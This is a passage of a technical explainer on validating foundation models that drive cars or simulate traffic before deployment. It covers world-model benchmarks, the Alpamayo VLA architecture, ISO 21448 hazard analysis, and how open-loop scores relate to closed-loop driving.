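# Foundation models as drivers and simulators: the risks in real-time decisions and how to validate before deployment

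## How a foundation model can choose actions or simulate the world

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. Familiar examples include large language models such as GPT and Gemini, and many newer models also handle images and video. Engineers have started to use foundation models in systems that make decisions in real time, most famously self-driving cars. A model can drive the car by turning camera images into a path for the vehicle, or it can simulate the traffic and pedestrians that another driving system meets in a test. Validation before deployment means checking whether the model does its job well enough before it is used around people who haven't agreed to be test subjects.

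### The decision loop and two ways to test it

Any system that acts step by step runs a loop in which it receives an observation, picks an action that changes the world, and receives a new observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) splits this loop into two functions. The policy takes the current state and returns an action. The world model takes the current state and an action, and returns the next state. In a car, the policy is the driving model, which chooses the vehicle's actions or planned path. The world model is optional because the next state comes from the real street.

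The world has a state s, which includes things no camera shows, such as whether the child behind the parked van is about to run. An action a moves the world to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the sensors then return an observation o with probability Ω(o | s′). *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) combines the two steps by summing Ω(o | s′) · T(s′ | s, a) over every possible s′, which gives the probability of observing o next. A world model approximates this probability without anyone carrying out the action. A good one must accurately estimate how likely each possible outcome is, and must do so from past observations because it has no access to the true state.

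A world model used as the environment for training or testing a driving model is called a learned simulator. A rollout is one simulated run, in which actions and predicted observations alternate. Simulation is useful where real actions are irreversible, which is one of the reasons the Qwen team gives for using it. A single network can both choose actions and simulate the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes separate simulators as well as models that learn prediction and action together. It still helps to validate the two jobs separately, because they fail in different ways.

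A test can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model works on recorded data, and its output does not change what happens next. For example, engineers play it the video of a human driver approaching a junction and compare the path it proposes with the path the human took. This is inexpensive to run and repeatable. However, if the model steers 20 centimetres too far left, the next frame still shows the road from where the human's car was, so the error does not affect what the model sees next. In a closed-loop test, the action moves the ego vehicle, the one under the system's control, and the next observation comes from the new position. The 20-centimetre error can then grow to a metre, or the model can correct it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction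 between a fixed trajectory from one initial observation and a policy that gets a fresh observation at every step.

Closed-loop testing needs an environment that responds to the model's actions, which can be a road, a test track or a simulator. A foundation model that simulates the world can therefore help test one that chooses actions.

### A grid world that compares the two jobs

In *Foundation Models as World Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) used the same language models both to choose actions and to simulate the world, in a 5-by-5 grid small enough to check completely. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. A move into the outer wall has no effect. Reaching one particular square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

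The six models, which range from Google's small Gemma 2b to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can do at the end of 2026. The design is still worth describing because it separates several abilities that a road test would mix together.

To test simulation, the researchers had each model predict all 100 possible transitions in the grid (25 squares times four moves). One prompt spelled out the rules (for example, "right" adds one to x), while a minimal prompt gave little more than the coordinates of two corners. To test how well the models chose actions, the researchers had each one choose moves over 100 episodes, under three prompts that encouraged different amounts of planning. In one version of this task, the goal was in the top-right corner and the prompt gave its location, and in the other, it was on a random square that the model had to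 find.

| Model | Transitions right, detailed rules | Transitions right, minimal rules | Reached known, fixed goal | Found hidden, random goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2b | 13% | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| Gemma 7b | 40% | 28% | 0% | 14–27% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 84% | 58% | 100% | 27–68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 89% | 95–100% | 43–49% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 96% | 99–100% | 70–84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 68–86% |

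The simulation errors clustered at the edges of the grid. The models mostly got the obvious case right, where a move into the wall leaves the agent in place. But sometimes they blocked other moves from the same squares too, as if an agent standing beside a wall couldn't walk along it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did this only under the minimal prompt. (The detailed prompt, as printed, keeps coordinates "lower than" n − 1, which read literally would abolish the top row and the right-hand column. Both models scored 100% anyway.)

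Even with a score of 96%, errors can accumulate when the model bases each prediction on the previous one. If every step had an independent 96% chance of being right, a 50-step rollout would be free of errors only about 13% of the time. The actual errors weren't independent. An agent that stayed near the wall would have met many of them, while one that kept to the middle of the grid would have met few. The model's accuracy in use therefore depends on where the agent goes, which can't be seen from a single average over all transitions.

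The models simulated chance less well than rules. The hidden-goal version needs a simulator that places the goal on each square equally often, so the researchers asked each model for 1,000 random locations, with the setting that controls variation in its output turned far up. No model came close to a uniform spread. GPT-4 also got simpler odds wrong. When asked to return 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, it returned 1 in 75% of cases. When the odds were 90 to 10, it gave the unlikely answer 3% of the time. Producing too few unlikely outcomes is a problem for a traffic simulator because those are usually the outcomes being tested.

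In the acting tasks, all the GPT and Gemini models were close to perfect when the goal was known, but none of them searched the whole grid reliably when it was hidden. They tended to get stuck in one region. Finding a hidden goal requires the model to keep track of where it has been and choose where to look next, and a driver at a blind junction faces a similar problem.

The researchers then trained a conventional reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, inside GPT-4's simulation and moved it to the true grid afterwards. It learned the fixed-goal task entirely in simulation. On the hidden-goal task, it quickly learned to search the true grid systematically, with far less real experience than an agent that started from scratch. GPT-4 chose goal squares unevenly, but there was enough variety for the agent to learn from, and experience on the true grid corrected the rest.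 A simulator's flaws matter more in testing than in training, because if the simulated run is the last check before release, nothing can correct for them until the system is on the road.

### What newer models changed

The best models have become much better at choosing actions. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability*, tested models on grids of 19 by 21 squares, showing them only a 5-by-5 window around their position. GPT-5 reached the goal in every run on all three layouts, and when told to explore it uncovered between 89% and 100% of the map. However, it took 48 steps on the middle layout, where the shortest path has 25. Without worked examples, seven of the nine models never reached the goal on that layout, while random moves succeeded 3% of the time. These models got stuck in loops, often repeating "up" and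 "right" in a corner. Oddly, GPT-5-mini failed every run on the middle layout but passed every run on the hard one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is less positive, reporting that even frontier models do poorly with a partial view and backtrack needlessly. The two papers' findings are fairly consistent if reaching the goal and wasting steps are measured separately.

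Simulation has improved less than one might guess from the perfect grid scores. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) collected 1,632 interaction histories from code, business software, games, science and dialogue, added one more action to each, and compared the response a model predicted with the one the program returned. GPT-6 Astra came first of 20 models with 49.57%, and Grok 4.6 was second with 28.13%. The average score fell from 43.49% when the action changed nothing to about 27% when it changed only the things it named, and to 5.10% when its effects spread to things it did not name.

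An action in the 5-by-5 grid changes only the agent's own position, but nearly every action in traffic also affects other road users. For example, when the ego vehicle brakes, it can make the car behind it brake and a cyclist between them swerve.

That 5.10% partly reflects how the benchmark works. An answer fails if any value in it is wrong, and almost all the items with spreading effects are long audits that depend on details from hundreds of turns earlier. (The ranking also needs care, because the researchers scored refusals by four Claude models as failures. Their employer, Patronus AI, sells a world model, which came 19th.) But long memory can't be the whole explanation. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) put the complete current state and the program code into the prompt, so the models had nothing to remember. Seven models, with their reasoning modes off, were nearly perfect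 when the state stayed the same. When one or two values had to change, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new state right 22% of the time, and 4% of the time when seven or more did.

These are mostly general models that nobody had trained to simulate, and training helps. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models with enough training on an environment's dynamics kept a coherent state over long runs and helped agents learn more efficiently, as long as the training covered the relevant behaviour. The Qwen team reports that agents gained more with simulated training than with real environments alone. These findings are consistent with the low benchmark scores, because a simulator can be wrong about many transitions and still be useful for practice.

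Several generations of language models have been poor at random sampling. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 separate draws from each of 15 distributions, and ten of the models matched none. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) shows that the bias can depend on the order of the options. Told to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up", but when the researchers reordered the list, they favoured "left" and "right". Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, compared 100 answers per problem with the true distribution, using a lenient statistical test that rejects only glaring mismatches. No model passed more than 40% of the 448 problems, and GPT-5.4 passed about 15%. Anyone building a simulator can get around this by drawing the random number with ordinary code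 and giving it to the model. Abaskohi and colleagues cite work in which frontier models turned a supplied random seed into the right distribution.

### The warning about driving

Sasso and colleagues discuss autonomous driving only in the closing statement on societal impact in their grid-world study. They describe their methods as "primarily benign in isolation", but warn that using foundation models as simulators or action selectors in dynamic, real-time settings such as driving would bring significant ethical and societal challenges. They call for rigorous validation to ensure that models behave as intended in varied and unforeseen circumstances, and offer their own search for errors as an example. They also see a large benefit if foundation models can simulate real situations, because simulation would become accessible and people could use it to train and evaluate decision-making systems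 extensively.

Applying these experiments to driving is a judgement, because a grid of 25 squares can't be evidence about cars. They do show why validation would be harder on a road. The researchers could check all 100 transitions in the grid, but nobody can list every transition on a road, so validation for driving has to rely on samples. The worst errors may occur in edge cases that no one thought to sample.

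Concerns about learned simulators predate current foundation models. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (He, Suau and Oliehoek, 2020) sped up a simulator by replacing part of it with a small neural network. They noted that simulators built by experts are generally easier to test and debug, whereas the learned part may fail on rare inputs, with catastrophic consequences if it helps control a critical system. They wanted extensive testing and regulation before anyone deployed such a simulator. A foundation model that generates the whole scene can go wrong in many more ways than their network, which only predicted how the rest of the environment affected one small part of it.

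### Inside a driving model

Most foundation models that drive are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and text and outputs actions, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a good example because the company has described its parts in detail. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), version 1.5 has the same architecture, with extra training to make the reasoning and the action agree.

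The first part is an image encoder. A language model processes tokens, which are small units of text, so the encoder has to convert images into a similar form. It cuts each image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. Self-driving cars often carry six to ten cameras, and each decision uses images from several moments, so the total soon reaches thousands of tokens, which take too long to process in a moving car. NVIDIA therefore also supports encoders that combine the images from different cameras first. One of these needs only 288 tokens for all the cameras at a given moment.

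A language model takes in the tokens, the car's recent motion and any navigation instruction. It then writes a reasoning trace, a short text about the scene and the intended manoeuvre, for instance that the car should yield because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing. NVIDIA required the people who wrote the training examples to pick the manoeuvre from a fixed list and to name only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. These rules were meant to stop the model from learning vague remarks about sunny weather, or explanations that depend on events after the decision.

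Then a third part, a separate and smaller network, generates the path using a technique called flow matching. During training, engineers mix a real driver's control values a with a random draw ε in proportion t, giving t·a + (1 − t)·ε. The network receives the mixture and learns to output the direction from the noise to the real values, which is a − ε. On the road there are no real values to mix in, so the generator starts with pure noise. It then takes ten steps, and at each one the network outputs a new direction and the generator moves a tenth of the way along it.

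For example, suppose the right acceleration is −2 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking, and the random draw is 1. The direction is then −2 − 1 = −3. Ten steps, each a tenth of that, take the value from 1 to −2. In practice, the network has to estimate the direction from the scene, and there may be more than one sensible answer, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Different draws of noise can then lead to different paths.

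The model outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one for each tenth of a second over about six seconds. Simple equations of motion turn these into positions. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with an acceleration of −2 m/s² slows to 9.8 m/s in a tenth of a second and moves 0.99 metres. NVIDIA found that predicting positions directly introduced sensor noise into training, and that predicting acceleration and curvature led to better closed-loop driving.

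The reasoning trace can influence the path through the language model's stored intermediate results, called the key-value cache. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the path generator can draw on the whole cache, which covers the images, the motion history and the trace. The design doesn't guarantee that the trace affects the path, and only an experiment can show whether it does. Generating the text token by token takes 78.5% of the computing time, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

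### Inside a video world model

A language model can simulate a grid in text, but a driving model with cameras needs images, which a video world model generates. Designs differ, but a common one works as follows.

1. An encoder compresses the last few frames into a compact array of numbers.
2. The model receives the ego vehicle's action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, or a planned path.
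3. Starting from noise, the model refines a compressed version of the next frame or frames, step by step, with the past frames and the action as its guide. This is much the same trick as the one that produces Alpamayo's path. Other designs predict the next frame as a string of tokens, as a language model predicts words.
4. A decoder turns the result back into pixels.
5. The new frames join the history, the driving model looks at them and picks its next action, and the cycle repeats.

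Developers train such a model on recorded drives, which include both the action and the frames that followed. The random numbers in step 3 come from an ordinary random number generator, so the failure of language models to simulate dice rolls doesn't carry over directly. Developers still need to check separately whether the resulting traffic has the right mix of common and rare events.

A conventional simulator instead keeps an explicit list of every vehicle with its position and speed, and moves the vehicles by rules or by replaying recordings. Rahmani and colleagues criticise this approach because simple rules fail to capture how people drive and react to each other. A video world model can learn that behaviour from data, but the basic design keeps no list of vehicles. When a van passes behind a lorry, only the model's internal numbers represent it, and no rule ensures that it reappears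 on the other side. Developers have been working on this problem. Sasso and colleagues point to Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, which generates interactive 3D environments at 24 frames per second with persistent memory for objects.

Recorded drives also consist mostly of competent driving. A system under test is rather likely to do something no human in the data ever did, and the simulator then has to extrapolate.

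### What real time adds

In the grid world, the goal stays in place however long GPT-4 takes to choose its next move. On a road, decisions have deadlines, so a good answer must also arrive in time. A study by He and colleagues showed this with a traffic light in a simulated network of nine intersections. The controller chose each signal by simulating many possible futures. With their approximate simulator, it could run more than twice as many simulations in the same time as with the exact one, and it managed traffic better when time was short. This advantage shrank as the time limit grew. A more accurate model can therefore be the worse choice if it is slower, and a test without a time limit won't reveal this.

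The world also moves while the model computes, so the plan is always based on where things were a moment earlier. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output for Alpamayo-R1. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in that time, and with a full second of delay it would cover 14. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this delay among the standard reasons why systems do worse in reality than in simulation, where actions take effect immediately.

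Driving also involves errors that can't be undone. A car that has drifted into the oncoming lane can steer back only while it still has time and room. In the grids, the agent can always turn around. Hitting a wall uses up one step, and GPT-5's 48-step detour counts as a complete success.

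## Defining the model's role and listing what can go wrong

A model's mistake can affect a vehicle on the road within a tenth of a second or only after months of development, depending on the role its developer gave it. The developer therefore has to state that role before anyone can list the hazards. Six roles are common, and they differ mainly in how many other things must go wrong before someone gets hurt.

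### Six roles and how an error reaches the road

The most direct role is sole driver, where one network turns sensor data into steering and braking. Tesla comes closest to this. According to Fortune (2025), the company finished replacing hand-written driving commands with a fully end-to-end network in September 2024. The page for the keynote *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) adds that the network uses only cameras, and that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin run without a safety driver. If such a network steers towards a stopped lorry, the car follows at once. (The label "end-to-end" only describes the main path from pixels to controls. A car may carry other protections, such as emergency braking, so the label doesn't settle the role by itself.)

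A developer can instead have a separate system check the planner's output. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave the reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". A planning error then affects the car's driving only if the check also misses it. How much the check helps depends on whether it and the planner fail independently. If both relied on the same perception data and that data omitted a car, the check would approve a path through it.

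As an adviser, the model passes information about the scene to a separate planner, which decides what the car does. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a vision-language model, trained using Gemini, that monitors for rare situations such as a burning vehicle. The lanes beside the fire may be physically clear, but the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The component that receives the signal is also a learned model, so this isn't a pure case of advice to a conventional planner. Wrong advice can cause a needless detour or worse. Missing advice is harder to notice, because the planner continues down a lane that looks free.

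An offline teacher is a large model that runs outside the car. Developers use its outputs to train a smaller student model, a process known as distillation, and install the student in the car. NVIDIA (2026) describes its Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", and the largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, takes up more than 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip. The student can copy the teacher's mistakes and make new ones. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists heavy compression for onboard use as a cause of lower robustness. The student therefore needs its own test, even if the teacher scores well. NVIDIA also offers Alpamayo 2 Super for labelling training data and critiquing other models. A developer who uses it to both train and evaluate the same student risks missing any error that the two models share.

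Flaws in a training simulator can teach a driving model bad habits that it carries onto the road. The company comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, has documented an example. Its older simulator could reproduce only small changes in speed, so the driving model saw few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed. *openpilot 0.11* reports that the resulting models "did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway". They also learned to exploit visual flaws in the simulation as cues, which don't exist on a real road. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) had described training driving models both in a simulator that reprojects recorded images and in a learned one. The new release relies on the learned simulator alone, and comma.ai says that its choice of highway speed has improved. The company expects driving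 models to stop exploiting the simulator's flaws as long as they are smaller than the simulator. This hypothesis is plausible, but I would still want it tested in each new version.

A test simulator's errors matter because people believe its results, even though it never controls the car. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve built its GAIA-3 world model for this kind of testing. Waymo and NVIDIA also have test simulators. If the simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, a driving model that would hit real ones passes the test. The simulator can also fail a good driving model, which wastes time but doesn't directly hurt anyone. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

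One foundation model can serve several roles at once. Waymo derives its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that grades its driving from the same model. Waymo presents this as a strength, because improving the shared model helps all three. But a blind spot in that model could also affect all three. For example, the driver might overlook a type of vehicle, the simulator might rarely generate it, and the critic might fail to flag the error. Real driving data offers a way to catch this, because it includes traffic the model didn't generate.

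### Declaring where the system will operate

A claim that a car drives safely means little unless the developer states its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. "City driving" is too vague to test. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives a hypothetical system a more precise domain of straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction and parking lanes alongside. A full declaration would add the maximum speed, the weather and the light, and state what the car does when it is about to leave the domain, for instance because it has started to snow.

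The developer can then combine these conditions with the things the car has to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) does this with a list of 21 driving behaviours. Each combination of a behaviour and a set of conditions produces a family of test scenarios with pass and fail criteria. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and 21 behaviours already give 420 combinations, before anyone varies the speed or the road layout.

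A single limit for each condition may also be too crude. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded drives with added noise, fog and changes of brightness. They treated a noise level as safe if the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. Across all drives, the highest safe noise level was 50. However, passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections were still safe at 70, the highest level tested, while nudging to the right around an obstacle was safe only up to 30. The researchers suggest that a traffic light stands out even in a noisy image, whereas to squeeze past a parked car the model must locate the lane edge to within centimetres.

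Some of these differences are shaky. The nudging result rests on seven clips, and when the researchers resampled the data, stop signals kept the higher limit in only 56% of the resamples. A more useful finding is that tolerance and severity can diverge. Among the cases where a disturbance changed the model's reasoning trace, 11.8% of those at stop signals fell into the two groups with the largest changes of path, against 2.9% for lane keeping. A developer who only asked when the errors begin would rate stop signals as the safer case. (These are differences between planned paths in an open-loop test, and the study did not measure crashes.)

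A learned simulator also needs a declared domain. It has to be wider than the car's because it must cover the conditions in which the car will drive and the mistakes the car might make there, such as drifting half a metre out of its lane.

### Hazard analysis under ISO 21448

A car can hit an object that its network never learned to recognise, even when the camera works and the software runs as written. Carmakers handle broken components and software faults under the ISO 26262 standard. Harm without such a fault falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers weaknesses in a system's specification or performance, including those of AI algorithms.

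Priyadershi and Frtunikj nevertheless write that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLA planners, and they use ISO 21448 as the closest available guide. AI is within that standard's general scope, but a developer still has to work out how to apply the analysis to a model that writes a reasoning trace and plans a path. ISO began work on a draft of the standard's second edition in July 2026.

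The analysis traces a chain of causes. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system, such as poor recognition of vehicles against a low sun. A triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes the weakness, here the low sun. Together they lead to hazardous behaviour, in this case a failure to brake. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the procedure.

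1. The developer specifies the system and its domain.
2. Analysts list hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, including some outside the declared domain. They drop a behaviour only if every hazard it leads to is either harmless or generally controllable.
3. They set an acceptance criterion, which states how much remaining risk is tolerable.
4. They look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, the developer changes the system or restricts its use, and the analysis starts again.
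5. Testers turn the acceptance criterion into pass or fail targets for particular tests. They run the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.
6. The developer reviews the evidence, decides whether to release the system, and monitors it on the road.

The acceptance criterion and the test target are easy to confuse. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that brakes when it shouldn't, causing the car behind to run into it. The criterion is that such braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If people drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is B = M/A. With made-up figures of 500 billion kilometres and 250,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. B expresses the tolerable risk. The test target is the distance a test car must drive to demonstrate that the system meets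 the criterion, and it depends on the test method and the statistics.

ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" means known to the developers. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios, together with a sufficiently low chance of meeting unknown, unsafe ones. Developers shrink Area 2 by fixing the system. They shrink Area 3 by finding its scenarios, which then move into Area 2, where developers can fix the system to handle them.

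*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of the search. It defines a safety margin g and runs generated scenarios in a simulator. If g drops below zero at any moment in a run, the system treats the scenario as a triggering condition and flags it as an Area 3 discovery, although strictly speaking the scenario belongs to Area 2 once found.

The areas classify a scenario for a particular version of the system. When a developer retrains a foundation model, a scenario that the old version handled well can become hazardous again, and the developer won't know until they repeat the test. This is a good reason to keep every old scenario in the test set.

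### Working through one hazard: a stationary vehicle in the lane

Suppose a driverless robotaxi's declared domain is city roads at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry or wet weather. The hazardous behaviour is failing to stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane or steer safely around it. A collision at that speed can injure people, and the passengers can't prevent it, so the hazard stays on the list. It would also stay on the list for a supervised system, because a driver could brake but might not be paying attention, which ISO gives as an example of foreseeable misuse.

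A pass criterion has to specify a distance. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car travels about 7 metres if half a second passes between the other vehicle coming into view and the brakes taking effect. Firm braking at 4 m/s² then takes another v²/2a = 13.9²/8, or about 24 metres. Leaving a 2-metre gap at the end brings the total to 33 metres. The criteria below build on that figure and are illustrative, since a developer would have to justify each one for its own vehicle and roads.

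| Possible cause | Test that would expose it | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Not seen:** the model does not detect the vehicle | Show stationary cars, lorries and trailers at many distances, in all declared weather and light | The model reports the vehicle in the correct lane from at least 40 m away, in every condition |
| **Seen but ignored:** the model detects the vehicle but plans a path through it | Run matched scenes with and without the vehicle | The plan stops or safely changes lane when the vehicle is there, and does not brake when it is absent |
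| **Acted on too late:** the plan is right but arrives too late | Run a closed-loop test at full speed on the car's own computer, with the vehicle coming into view at 33 m or more | Braking takes effect within 0.5 s, and the car stops at least 2 m short or passes safely |
| **Never simulated:** the simulator omits such vehicles, or lets them move or vanish | Check how often they appear, place some at known positions, and repeat a sample on a test track | All declared conditions appear, each vehicle stays put until the car has stopped or passed, and stopping points match the track to within 1 m |

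Testers could not tell from a crash in a closed-loop test which cause was responsible, so the tests need to isolate each one. To check whether an end-to-end model has seen the vehicle, testers need an output besides the path. Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, can answer questions about a scene and mark the relevant part of the image. A correct answer rules out only the first cause, because the model may describe the stopped lorry accurately and still drive into it. The matched scenes are therefore necessary.

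The empty scene in each matched pair checks that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily. A developer could pass every test with a stationary vehicle by making the car brake for anything that looks vaguely like one. The car would then brake for shadows and for cars parked beside the lane, and the car behind might hit it. Developers therefore need to test for missed braking and unintended braking together.

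Some versions of the scenario are impossible to pass by braking alone. Suppose the van ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car only 15 metres away. After the same half-second delay, about 8 metres remain. Even with emergency braking at 8 m/s², the robotaxi would hit the car at about 29 km/h. If there is no free lane to steer into, the mistake happened earlier, when the robotaxi drove too close behind a van that blocked its view. A criterion for this case has to cover following distance as well as reaction time.

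The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook, because a missing scenario produces no failed test. A demonstration of Waymo's world model (Waymo, 2026) does include this scenario, with a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane and fast traffic around it. The choice of training simulator may also affect how a driving model handles this kind of hazard, since comma.ai reports that the model trained in its learned simulator controls speed better and reacts noticeably better around parked cars. This evidence is only suggestive, because comma.ai gives no figures for the parked-car result and parked cars are often beside the lane rather than in it.

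Deliberately misleading inputs also belong on the list of hazard sources, although ISO 21448 leaves attacks on vehicle security to ISO/SAE 21434.

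## Testing the driving model in interactive, real-time conditions

The pass criteria for the stationary vehicle included a closed-loop test run in real time on the car's own computer. Most published scores for driving models come from easier tests, in which the model either plans a path through a recording that its plan can't change or drives in a simulator that pauses until the model responds.

### How a bad driver gets a good open-loop score

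The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the model's proposed path and the one the human driver took. A model can do well on it without any view of the road, because cars mostly keep their current speed and direction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best models of its time on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives.

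A driving model can have a low average error even if it never brakes. Suppose the human drives at a steady speed in 95 of 100 recorded moments and brakes at 4 m/s² in the other five. A model that always continues at the current speed makes no error in the 95 steady moments. In the other five, it ends up 18 metres too far ahead after three seconds (½ × 4 × 3²). Its average error across all 100 moments is therefore 0.9 metres.

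In closed loop, copying recent motion can also leave the car stuck. A car waiting at a red light has been standing still, so a model that continues the car's recent motion will stay put when the light turns green. Researchers call this causal confusion. A car's recent motion correlates with its next action in the recordings, and the model learns to treat the motion as the cause of the action.

Small steering errors compound in closed loop because recorded drives mostly show the road from the middle of the lane. Once a model has drifted half a metre, its input shows the road from a position that is rare in those recordings, which makes another error more likely.

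### Whether better open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, replaces the distance measure with something closer to safety. It moves the car along the proposed path for four seconds and checks what would have happened. The result is the PDM Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions and DAC for staying on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. Each is scored from 0 to 1. A car that leaves the drivable area scores 0 overall, however comfortable the ride, while one that makes only 80% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores 92%. The test is still open-loop. The model plans once, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the car cuts in front of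 them.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with game-style graphics and traffic that reacts. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each mistake, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The score is useful for comparing research models, but it would be a very poor acceptance criterion because a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route gets 50 points, while a car that stops safely after 40% of the route gets 40.

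Wang and colleagues at Bosch gathered published results for 15 models and found eight with complete scores on both benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between PDMS and the driving score, ρ was 0.90. Between the old distance measure and the driving score, which they could check on seven models, it was −0.36. A negative value is expected because a smaller distance is better, but one this weak could easily be chance with seven models. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

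NAVSIM is thus a much better screen than distance, but the 0.90 correlation comes from only eight models, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Even a correct ranking doesn't mean the top-ranked model is safe, since the model with the highest driving score completed only 70% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

SafeDrive had the best values of the eight models for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and it came third on NAVSIM. In CARLA it came fifth, overtaken by VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. The researchers think that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow, but this doesn't fit their own data very well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of those two models (84.3 against 82.3 and 81.8), and the CARLA comparison uses a version of the driving score that reports slowness separately. Closed-loop driving may take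 skills that none of the NAVSIM measures capture. Noise may also play a part, because the same model's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive trailed the two by 7 and 9.

The collision measure alone was a poor predictor (ρ = 0.45), while the progress measure was much better (ρ = 0.83). All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little variation to correlate. This is a problem because developers most need to know about rare collisions before release.

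Open-loop tests can be more informative within a single family of models. Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together along a predictable curve as one type of model received more data and computing power, but this relationship did not hold across different designs. A developer that has measured the curve for its own model could use open-loop scores to choose which versions to put through a full closed-loop test.

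Another problem is that developers now optimise for the score. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team that reaches a PDMS of 90.7. The last stage of its training uses PDMS as a reward. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates 53 candidate paths and picks one with a small network trained to predict the components of PDMS. This raises its score from 90.7 to 94.2. Optimising for PDMS is legitimate, since driving models should avoid collisions, but it makes the score a weaker guide to whatever it leaves out, such as how other drivers react. The network that picks the path also adds 96 milliseconds and was left out of the closed-loop test in CARLA to save time, so the configuration tested there was not the one that scored 94.2.

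### Pseudo-simulation as a compromise

Closed-loop simulation is slow because each step depends on the one before. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs less computation, and this test became the second version of NAVSIM.

1. The model receives real camera images and plans four seconds ahead. A simple simulator moves the car along this path, among vehicles that slow down for it, and scores the result.
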